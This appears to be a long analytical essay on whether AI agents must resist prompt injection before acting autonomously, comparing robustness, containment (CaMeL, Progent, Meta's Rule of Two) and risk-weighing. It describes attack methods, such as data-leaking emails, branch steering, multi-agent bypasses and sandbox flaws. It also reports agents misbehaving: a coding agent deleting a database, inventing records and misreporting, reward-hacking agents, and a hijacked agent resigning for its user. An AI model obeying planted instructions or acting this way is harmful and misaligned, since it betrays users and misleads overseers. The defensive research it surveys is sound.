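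Hendrycks and colleagues observe that this puts the reward model under the same kind of pressure as an attacker would. Its scores only approximate what people want, and training rewards the main model for any answer that scores too highly. They therefore want learned reward functions to be adversarially robust and developers to test them regularly for loopholes. Optimisation can expose loopholes in handwritten rules too. In a boat-racing game, an AI agent got a high score without finishing the race, while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

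Training can find faults in a reward model the way random testing does, by trying many answers. A reward model might be sensible except that it scores one answer in 10,000 far higher than it deserves. A developer who checks 100 random answers will miss the fault 99% of the time. A training process that tries 100,000 answers will come across it about ten times, and each time it will adjust the main model to produce more answers of that kind. This can happen without any understanding of the reward model's weakness or any intention to exploit it.

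Gleave and colleagues describe the problem in terms of a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which train or check it. They emphasise that the optimiser can be much simpler than the helper it exploits. Their attack on KataGo began with a randomly initialised player that was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time. The attack needed 6% against a version they had hardened. For language models, they report that reward models still give high scores to some gibberish.

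Developers commonly limit this kind of exploitation by penalising the main model for straying too far from its starting point. They maximise

average reward score − β × KL(new model ‖ original model),

where the KL divergence measures how different the new model's outputs have become from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the main model close to ordinary text, where the reward model's scores are more reliable, but also limits how much it can learn. The penalty restricts the search and leaves the reward model's faults in place.

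The danger depends on how developers use the helper. In a table of ratings they call subjective, Gleave and colleagues list the risk of exploitation as high for training on a learned reward model and for methods in which AI systems help people judge work that is hard to check. They list it as low to medium for learning by imitation, where the main system only has to match examples, and for tools that inspect a finished system. But a developer whose expensive model fails a final inspection will probably adjust the training and try again, and after enough rounds the training process is optimising against the inspection too.

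People can correct a reward model during training if they notice what is going wrong. Sometimes they don't notice, as when one system learned to look as if it was grasping an object without doing so. How serious the problem is in practice depends on whether people can correct the reward model as fast as the system being trained learns to exploit it, which the essay does not measure.

The alignment argument calls for robustness in the judge, not necessarily in the agent, so it supports a different precondition from the one about planted emails. Gleave and colleagues say that a main system with good aims would not necessarily be dangerous just because outsiders could exploit it. They worry more about a main system that has learned the wrong aims from a faulty judge. Such a system could be unfit to act alone even if it ignored every planted instruction.

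### An absolute condition and a graded one

Taken literally, the requirement that an agent resist attack before it is given autonomy would rule out every existing system. Gleave and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, no machine learning system solving a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. The requirement would also rule out every human employee, since people can be tricked too. Because nothing meets the requirement, it cannot help anyone decide which agents to trust with which tasks.

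A defender of this view could accept this result and say that no AI agent should have autonomy yet. Our trust in fallible employees is not a perfect precedent for trusting agents, because agents can be copied and attackers can rehearse against them. But the defender would have to forbid even agents whose failures could do very little harm, and it is hard to see what that would achieve.

The more common reply is to require more robustness where failure would be more dangerous. Al-Refai and colleagues propose an assurance framework for agents similar to the graded certification used in aviation and car engineering, which sets requirements for components in the same way. They also draw on the operational design domain, the set of conditions that a system's designers built it for. The system should recognise when it has left those conditions and fall back to safe behaviour, although an attacker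 will try to make the conditions look normal.

Gleave and colleagues set a deliberately low bar. They would count adversarial robustness as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. By this standard, it would be tolerable for attackers to permanently trick an AI system into giving them 10% more resources in a trade. Attackers could even divert most of the system's resources for a while, as long as the harm was not permanent and they eventually ran out of such tricks.

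Grading keeps the condition from being absurd, but it also makes the condition depend on the advantages and disadvantages of using the agent. Engineers can grade a mechanical part by how often it fails, because wear does not depend on anyone's plans. But an agent's failure rate under attack depends on how hard the attacker tries, and an agent that survives 100 attempts may fail within 10,000. Each grade therefore needs its own threat model, and someone has to decide how much risk the agent's work justifies.

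The principles from the Singapore meeting allow people to relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. But a good record with ordinary users is mainly evidence about accidents rather than attacks. An attacker who has found a weakness may even have a reason to wait until the agent can approve larger payments before exploiting it.

The largest concession is that some attacks will succeed. If one message can trick an agent into losing 10% in a trade, another might trick it into giving away everything, unless something other than the agent's judgement limits the size of the trade. Despite their entry requirement, Tomašev and colleagues describe enforcing safety at the system level as "more robust" than relying on defences that try to recognise malicious prompts. Gleave and colleagues are likewise most hopeful about methods that still work when some of the models they use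 are vulnerable. They compare these methods to limiting a program's privileges so that a flaw in it can do less damage, but add that a small, trusted core would still have to withstand attack.

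## The view that the system around the agent must contain a successful attack

Supporters of containment expect some attacks to succeed, which supporters of robust agents also concede. They argue that if nobody can show that a model resists every planted instruction, designers should assume that attackers will sometimes deceive it and should limit what it can do when that happens.

### Deception as part of the job

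OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) bases its argument on attacks the company has seen. Early attackers could edit a Wikipedia article to include instructions for any AI agent that read it, and models often followed them. As models got better at ignoring plain instructions, attackers turned to social engineering, using the kind of plausible story that fraudsters tell people. In an example that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email is written to look like a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. Among ordinary chores, it says that the reader's assistant has full authority to fetch employee profiles, and it asks the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

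Filters that scan incoming text usually miss attacks like this one. To catch it, a filter might need information about whether the meeting ever took place. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the same job would have. A customer-service worker who can grant refunds will meet people who lie about late deliveries. The company can't reasonably expect the worker to catch every lie, so its software caps the refunds each customer can get, which limits the money lost to a successful lie.

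OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security, to find where such caps belong. An attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For an email assistant, the source is the inbox, and one sink is the ability to send messages. Removing either stops the attack. OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, works at the sink. It tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. According to OpenAI, most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but the article gives no figures for the model or for Safe Url.

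David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre reaches a similar position based on how language models work. A "confused deputy" is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no firm boundary between instructions and data. He therefore advises designers to assume that a successful injection could let an attacker do anything the agent's tools allow. If an organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards, he says, the job may not suit a language model. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal it.

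### Dangerous combinations of powers

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), Simon Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. A single tool can provide all three. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could open private code, read public bug reports that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes.

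External communication is hard to remove because an agent can leak stolen data in the web address of an image it loads or a link the user clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks, and says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Those vendors cannot help users who combine tools from different suppliers themselves.

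Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a rule about autonomy. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs (A);
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B);
- it can change state or communicate externally (C).

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously, and needs at least human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

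Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can drop A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders. Dropping B means running it without real private data, which is useful mainly for testing. The developer can drop C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

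Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, although news reports, including Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, treat the two sets of properties as the same. An attacker who gets an assistant to mark a deadline email as read has changed the state of the mailbox without sending anything out. Willison's test misses this attack, while Meta's rule would require supervision. Neither prevents the assistant from leaving the email out of its summary. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence" results of injection, but an incomplete summary could cause someone to miss a contract deadline.

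### One request through CaMeL

Rules about which powers an agent may combine treat the agent as a single unit. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the agent instead, building on Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern from 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content and cannot call tools.

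*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that the CaMeL team found in Willison's pattern. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. Anyone who can write in the notes may get the quarantined model to return a different address. The plan is unchanged, but the document goes to the attacker.

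CaMeL adds a way of tracking where each piece of data came from. Suppose the user tells the assistant, "Send the report to the address in this email." The privileged model sees only this sentence and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which, adapted from Willison's example of a similar request, might look like this:

```
message = open_selected_email()
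address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address is given?", message)
report  = open_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attach=report)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and labels the message as coming from an outside source. The quarantined model reads the message and has to return something in the form of an email address, which gets the same label because it was derived from the message. The report also has a label, which can record who may read it. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a preset policy. In Willison's example, the policy allows sending only to a trusted recipient, and the system can ask the user about anyone else.

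Suppose the message also contains an order to forward all the user's password-reset emails to a stranger. However persuasive the order is, the emails are not forwarded, because the model that wrote the program never received the message, the program has no such step, and the quarantined model has no tools. This protection works even if neither model detects the attack, which is its main advantage over training a model to refuse.

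A planted sentence that gives a false address gets further. The quarantined model may well return the attacker's address, and the program will pass it to the sending step. Only the policy can then stop the report from being sent. If the address is unfamiliar, the system asks the user or refuses. But a new client's genuine address is unfamiliar too, so the user sees the same question in both cases. If the attacker wrote the entire email, the attacker's address really is "the address in this email", and no label can show that the user would not have wanted the report sent there.

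The false address might instead belong to a trusted colleague who should not see this report. A policy that checks only whether the recipient is trusted would let the report through, but one that also checks a label listing the report's permitted readers would block it if the label were correct.

Untrusted text can also influence which of the program's existing branches runs, though it cannot add a new one. If the user asks the agent to send a report at once if an email is urgent and otherwise to save a draft, the email's sender can get the report sent by calling the email urgent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this "branch steering".

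If the user had asked for a summary of the email, a hostile sender could still have made the summary false. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that affect only text. The designers also demonstrated two side channels, or indirect ways for information to leak. In one, an attacker tries to trigger an error in the program, and whether the error occurs can reveal something about data the attacker cannot read directly.

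### What the separation costs

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material for 97 everyday tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues take these figures, which are for OpenAI's o3 model, from the original paper. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

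The loss can be much larger. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent assigns work to four specialist agents. On 112 tasks, putting every agent behind CaMeL cut the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average cut was 13.4 points.

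Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the planning model to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen it. An ordinary agent can read the output and adjust. CaMeL performed reasonably only once every tool came with a full description of its output format. Stronger models generally coped better, so the difficulty may keep shrinking, though the trend was not entirely consistent.

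They also found that CaMeL's protection can disappear when agents work together, even if every agent runs CaMeL correctly. In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither the coordinator's planner nor the database agent's planner receives the instruction, and both programs run as intended. The coordinator then puts the summary into its message to a third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planner receives the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the data to the attacker.

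Peters-Gill and colleagues repair this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction derived from a tool's output. They tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the repaired version. The repair lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. They ran CaMeL without policies on which data could go where, so these results show only that attackers could not change the plan. A false address of the kind described above could still have got through.

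### An adaptive test of rules outside the model

Defences that train a model to refuse malicious text, or that filter such text out, have often done well against fixed sets of attacks and then failed when attackers adapted. Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers have mostly tested systems like CaMeL on fixed sets too. In June 2026 they reported an adaptive test of one such system, Progent, but they did not test CaMeL.

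Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the task allows. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them after seeing what the tools return. The researchers attacked this model by disguising each malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step that the task needed, so that the model might add it to the permitted list.

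The agent, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, also wrote the rules. It worked on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, with every available attack goal, and the researchers repeated the study three times.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: attacks that succeeded | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack: attacks that succeeded | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
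| Email, calendar and files: attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average share of tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Adapting the attack did not raise its average success, but this is weaker evidence for the rules than it seems. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their disguise made the planted text less commanding, so the agent itself obeyed it less often. In banking, success rose from 4 to 8 of 216 attempts, which is too few to show much. The three repetitions gave similar results largely because they used the same tasks with nearly all the randomness turned off, so they are little guide to results on other tasks. The zeros in the third setting reflect the agent's own behaviour, since even without a defence it read the planted instructions, ignored them and answered the user's question.

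Progent made the agent much less useful. The agent completed 47.5% of the Slack tasks without Progent and 20.8% with it. Its success on email, calendar and file tasks fell by about half, although its success on banking tasks was unaffected. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and about one in nine of the standard attacks on Slack still succeeded.

The researchers did not try attacks computed from the model's internal parameters, or attacks that reach their goal using only actions the rules already permit. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds this type of security tool, and they describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. Progent's developers had earlier attacked its rule-writing model in a similar way, with GPT-4o, and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

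This evidence modestly supports the idea that rules outside the model are harder to beat than a model's own judgement. The design itself is still the better argument, because code that never interprets an email cannot be persuaded by it. This argument applies only partly to Progent, because the model that writes its rules does read untrusted material.

### Filters and classifiers around Claude Opus 5

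Developers of commercial agents also use safeguards that are easier to add but cannot offer guarantees. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes two. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. A classifier then examines the model's proposed actions and blocks those that seem dangerous. Anthropic calls the combination "auto mode".

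In the browser test, Opus 5 worked in 129 simulated environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers, who had 10 attempts at each. With extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and no safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in 11 environments, while none succeeded with auto mode. The safeguards seem to have made a large difference, since the number of environments with a successful attack also fell from 71 to zero for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

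Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of what attackers might try, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic describes attackers who refine their attacks by interacting with the model, but does not mention any separate effort to get past the probes and the classifier. Anthropic does give the attackers some advantages they would usually lack, such as repeated attempts on a known target. The browser results do not count the legitimate actions that auto mode blocked.

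Anthropic also says that the two safeguards fail independently because they act at different points. If each missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, one attack in a hundred would get past both. If the misses overlapped, as many as one in ten could. The browser test measured only the two safeguards together, so its results can't show which case is closer to the truth.

In other settings, where Anthropic added probes without the classifier, some attacks still succeeded. With thinking enabled and 200 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios without the probes and in 4 with them. In tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded in 1 of 14 scenarios with or without the probes. Anthropic nevertheless trusts auto mode enough to have made it the default for several paid plans in Claude Code, its coding agent, as Willison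 noted in 2026.

### Attacks that stay within the limits

Critics object that attacks can succeed when only two of the dangerous properties are present. Ariel Fogel of OWASP made this point in a 2026 conference talk, though Infosecurity Magazine does not identify the research he had in mind. The objection doesn't really depend on that research, and Willison, posting as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta had marked as safe the combination of untrusted inputs and the power to change state. An agent with no private data can still do damage if it obeys a stranger who tells it to delete a shared document.

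Removing untrusted inputs is not always possible either, because trusted sources can turn hostile. Help Net Security describes a package called postmark-mcp, which connected agents to outside tools. Its publisher released 15 clean versions before adding a line of code that stole data. An agent restricted to approved sources would have accepted it. Narisetty and colleagues consider assigning labels the least developed part of all these systems, since everything else depends on someone correctly deciding what to trust.

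Attackers can also do harm through actions that the rules permit. A flaw in the coding tool Cursor let an attacker alter the agent's working environment so that a harmless, pre-approved command ran the attacker's code. Help Net Security points out that the list of approved commands made the attack easier, because nobody had to confirm those commands. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, another coding tool, the agent's own output could redefine the boundary of the sandbox meant to confine it. In a simpler case from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a sandbox that lets an agent send email also lets it send stolen data in a plausible-looking email. CaMeL's labels are meant to catch that, because they track the data as well as the action.

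These flaws are reasons to doubt particular boundaries more than the use of boundaries in general. Engineers can fix a sandbox that accepts commands from the agent inside it, but nobody knows how to fix a model's susceptibility to persuasion. However, when an attacker obtains a refund within the permitted limit, there is no programming error to fix, so the system can at most keep the limit low.

The objection about usefulness is harder to answer, because the protection comes from restricting what the agent can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses several related designs proposed by 11 researchers from companies and universities. The researchers acknowledged that these designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Some ordinary requests need what the designs forbid. Narisetty and colleagues give the example "Read this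 email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar", which requires the stranger's text to affect what the agent does.

CaMeL usually asks the user for approval, which brings back the human supervision that autonomy was supposed to remove, along with approval fatigue. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Meta admits that its rule will not easily fit some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, because nobody is there to approve anything. It hopes that other AI systems may eventually supervise agents, but those systems would also have to resist attack.

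### A condition on the system

Containment mostly moves the robustness condition from the model to the system. Meta's rule is still a precondition for autonomy, since an agent with all three properties may not act alone. The rule applies only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", so Meta expects to let a robust enough model act alone even with all three. OpenAI likewise calls safe interaction with a hostile outside world "necessary for fully autonomous agents", but does not require the model to achieve it on its own.

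Moving the condition from the model to the system around it makes it easier to meet in some respects, because an engineer can examine a short policy about who may receive a file far more thoroughly than anyone can examine a language model.

The parts that enforce the limits still have to withstand attack. In CaMeL these are the interpreter, the labels and the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises using Python for the plans, because features such as a program's ability to inspect itself make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. It recommends a smaller language built for security, with simple conditions and loops that must end. With auto mode, the enforcing parts include AI classifiers, so the developer has to ask whether they can withstand attack, which is the question containment was meant to avoid asking about the agent. The job-applicant attack showed that a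 system made of secure agents may not be secure, so the condition also has to cover the connections between them.

The surrounding system cannot replace robustness in the agent for harms like the false summary, because CaMeL's policies have no action to block. A company could let a well-contained assistant file its mail unsupervised and still have good reason not to rely on its summaries of that mail.

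## The view that attack is one risk to be weighed among others

A deployer could treat attack as one more source of harm, rather than making resistance to attack a condition of autonomy, for the agent or for the system around it. The deployer would estimate how much damage attackers are likely to do, add the damage from ordinary errors, and let the agent act alone if the total is small compared with the value of its work. Security is never complete, and people already rely on cars, employees and computer systems that a determined attacker could defeat.

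### The attacker's cheapest option

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised the many papers that presented defending image classifiers against tiny changes as security. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need a change that no person could detect, but found no compelling example. Pirates who stream a boxing match past a copyright filter, for example, can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate the visible changes.

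Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is a stop sign. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign could compute a subtle pattern, print it and hope it fools the car's classifier. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is far easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs down and some junctions that should have a sign never had one. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes better but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

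They also describe statistical malware detectors. These make some errors in ordinary tests, so companies often assume that a motivated attacker could get past them. Companies still use them where attackers have little financial reason to try, or to sort suspicious files for human experts. Such a detector would fail an absolute robustness condition but is still worth running. Agents are a harder case because a hijacked agent can do harm that would not otherwise have happened, while a detector that misses a virus leaves its owner about as badly off as if there were no detector.

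Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised research-style defences. The gradients in the title are calculations that show which small changes to an input will push a model towards a mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to account for what an attack costs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with systems that watch networks for intruders, cites them as observing that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. It adds that most defences against such attacks are expensive in that field and achieve little.

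This evidence is less reassuring about language models. Nobody needs gradients to write a persuasive email, so prompt injection is itself a simple tactic.

### Agents and people who fall for scams

OpenAI makes the comparison with human victims in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its AI browser. The company thinks prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

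Employers give staff access to bank accounts and confidential files even though fraudsters deceive some employees. If an agent is at least as hard to deceive as the person who would otherwise do the job, it seems inconsistent to allow the person and forbid the agent. OpenAI's long-term goal is for users to trust an agent with their browser as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

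Applying this standard requires measuring how often people and agents fall for the same messages while doing the same work. OpenAI's post has no such figures for either. Agents may also make different kinds of mistakes. OpenAI trained a language model to search for attacks on Atlas, and one email it wrote told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. It is hard to imagine a human assistant making that mistake, though one might fall for a fake invoice.

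Copies of an agent also share weaknesses in a way that employees do not. OpenAI does not use the comparison to excuse the present level of risk. It advises users to stay logged out of websites when possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions that leave the agent to decide what actions are necessary.

### A calculation of expected harm

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 untrusted pages a year, 1 in 1,000 of them carries an attack, and each attack succeeds 0.2% of the time. All three inputs are invented, although testers have measured a success rate as low as the third. The expected number of hijacks per agent per year is

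pages read × share carrying an attack × share of attacks that succeed = 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.02.

The agent meets ten attacks a year and has about a 2% chance of falling for at least one, which its owner might find acceptable. Across a million such agents, attackers would succeed about 20,000 times a year.

Whether 20,000 hijacks are too many depends on how much each one costs. At an average of $500 (also invented), the expected loss is $10 per agent per year. Suppose the agent's work is worth $1,000 a year, and a defence that stopped every hijack would reduce that work by one-twelfth, the reduction CaMeL caused on AgentDojo. The defence would cost the owner about $83 a year, so accepting the hijacks would be cheaper.

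Now suppose that hijacks are just as frequent, but one in 100 costs $1 million and the rest still cost $500. The average cost rises to about $10,500 and the expected loss to about $210 per agent per year, so the defence is worth buying. A company with 1,000 agents would suffer about 20 hijacks a year but would go five years, on average, between the million-dollar ones, so it could easily conclude from its own records that hijacks are cheap.

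The deployer may not bear the losses from an attack. If a hijacked assistant sends fraudulent invoices to its owner's customers, the customers lose the money. A deployer that counts only its own losses will accept more risk than those customers would.

### When attackers copy what works

The 0.2% figure is an average over many different attacks, most of which may never work. It rises if attackers learn which ones work. In the table below, some attacks are copies of a text that works half the time, and the rest still succeed 0.2% of the time. Each agent meets ten attacks a year, as before.

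| Share of attacks that are copies | Average success rate | Agents hijacked at least once in a year, per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | about 20,000 |
| 1% | 0.7% | about 68,000 |
| 10% | 5.2% | about 410,000 |
| 50% | 25.1% | about 940,000 |

The agents in the table are no weaker than before. The attackers have only stopped using texts that fail. If success also attracted more attackers, the share of pages carrying an attack would rise too.

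The number of hijacks depends heavily on how quickly defenders respond. If the copied text made up 10% of attacks for one week before the developer blocked it, it would cause roughly 10,000 extra hijacks among the million agents, instead of several hundred thousand over a year. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker has to move first, because the defender can train on examples of a fixed method of attack. OpenAI trains on attacks seen outside the company and tries to find others before outsiders do. But a covert attack, like the one that hides a deadline email, could circulate for much longer than a week.

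The timing of hijacks also affects the harm. Twenty thousand hijacks spread over a year would give banks and support staff time to deal with each one, while the same number in an afternoon might overwhelm them. Expected harm is a poor guide here unless it includes the extra damage from simultaneous failures.

### Altered road signs and commercial cars

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although organisations run them as parts of larger systems. Attacks on road-sign recognition show how much this can matter. By 2018 researchers had fooled sign-recognition models with stickers and posters on physical signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported what it called the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using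 altered speed limit signs in realistic driving conditions.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025. They took published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the software and tried them on four car models from leading US brands, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. They designed the stickers on publicly available recognition models, because an outsider would not know how the cars' own software works.

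In a test of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, the attack had no effect in 28. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. But an attack worked every time against certain functions of certain cars. The low overall rate should not reassure people who drive those cars, and an attacker could learn which cars they are.

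Wang and colleagues think that much of the gap comes from a memory that the cars' designers built in. Once the car has detected a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. To hide a sign, an attacker has to fool the car at every moment when it might detect the sign, whereas to make it see a false sign, an attacker has to succeed only once. With n independent chances to detect a sign and a probability p of fooling the car each time, the two attacks succeed with probability

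hiding a sign: pⁿ; showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When a car remembers the signs it has detected, its driver is better protected from hidden signs but more vulnerable to false ones. Suppose the car has ten chances to detect a sign. A sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time on each chance hides it on all ten only 35% of the time. A false sign that fools the car just 10% of the time on each chance fools it at least once 65% of the time. These numbers only illustrate the effect, because real detections are not independent.

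The car tests support the view that deployers should assess the whole product and not assume the worst from results on the model alone. The tests don't measure how often people attack cars on public roads, because researchers staged every attack. Gilmer and colleagues observe that people already knock over stop signs, though those people may not be trying to fool cars' software.

### Planted instructions outside the laboratory

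Security researchers have demonstrated serious prompt injections against products that people use. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the attack of the same name on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking anything. The attack got past Microsoft's injection filter and its removal of suspicious links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft Teams service on the list of permitted addresses.

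Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers. A severity score describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, but a deployer weighing risks also needs to know how often attackers exploit it.

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent put inbox data into a web address and visit it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by August 2025, and the disclosure gave no evidence that anyone had used it against the public. But the agent visited the address from the service's own computers, so a victim's browser and a company's monitoring software might have had no record of it. The lack of reported victims is therefore only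 weak evidence that no data was stolen.

Google looked for attacks that other people had planted on the public web. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a web archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. They searched for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", used the Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place, and checked the results by hand. Many of the matches were articles about prompt injection.

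Most of the real injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number aimed to steal data, and some told the user's AI assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google judged these crude and unlikely to succeed. Not every instruction to an AI is hostile. *Fooling AI Agents*, an article by a security company's research team, Unit 42, opens with a note telling agents not to obey the attacks it quotes.

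The number of planted texts that Google classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so its study cannot replace the invented figure of 1 page in 1,000. The archive it searched leaves out most social media, and the search could miss unusual wording. Most importantly, Google counted the planted texts but did not count how many agents obeyed them.

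Unit 42 found more serious examples, including attempts at unauthorised payments. In December 2025 it reported a page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount, with hidden text claiming that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. The likely target was an AI system that screens advertisements. Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against such attacks, describes them as actively weaponised but says it knows of no confirmed case in which one succeeded against a deployed system of this kind.

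The incidents with the clearest damage have causes other than prompt injection. Help Net Security, reporting on OWASP's June 2026 review of agent security, calls prompt injection the technique that connects most of the incidents. But its opening case is a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. An automated attack program obtained the password-like token that let it publish new versions, and people downloaded the backdoored package nearly 47,000 times in three hours. In another case, with no attacker involved, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database, invented thousands of records and wrongly said the deletion was irreversible.

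| Case | Real attacker? | Prompt injection? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No, researchers | Yes, along with gaps in other safeguards | No known exploitation against customers |
| ShadowLeak | No, researchers | Yes | No evidence of a public campaign |
| Advertisement for glasses | Yes | Yes | No confirmed success |
| LiteLLM backdoor | Yes | No, a stolen publishing token | Nearly 47,000 downloads |
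| Replit deletion | No | No, the agent's own error | Loss of a production database |

A more robust model would not have kept the backdoor out of LiteLLM, and resistance to planted instructions would not have stopped Replit's agent from deleting the database. Tighter permissions might have prevented the deletion, whatever its cause.

### Two explanations for a low count

OWASP's 2026 list of the ten biggest risks for language model applications has a similar pattern on a larger scale. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. OWASP gave the incidents a quarter of the weight in the ranking and practitioners' votes three-quarters. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, though it would not have made the list on incidents alone.

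Misinformation, meaning wrong or misleading output that a person or program relies on, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. This is good evidence for weighing attack against ordinary error, because a company that spent its whole budget on injection might neglect failures that turn up more often. However, a vulnerability database records the flaws that people found and chose to report, not the harm they caused.

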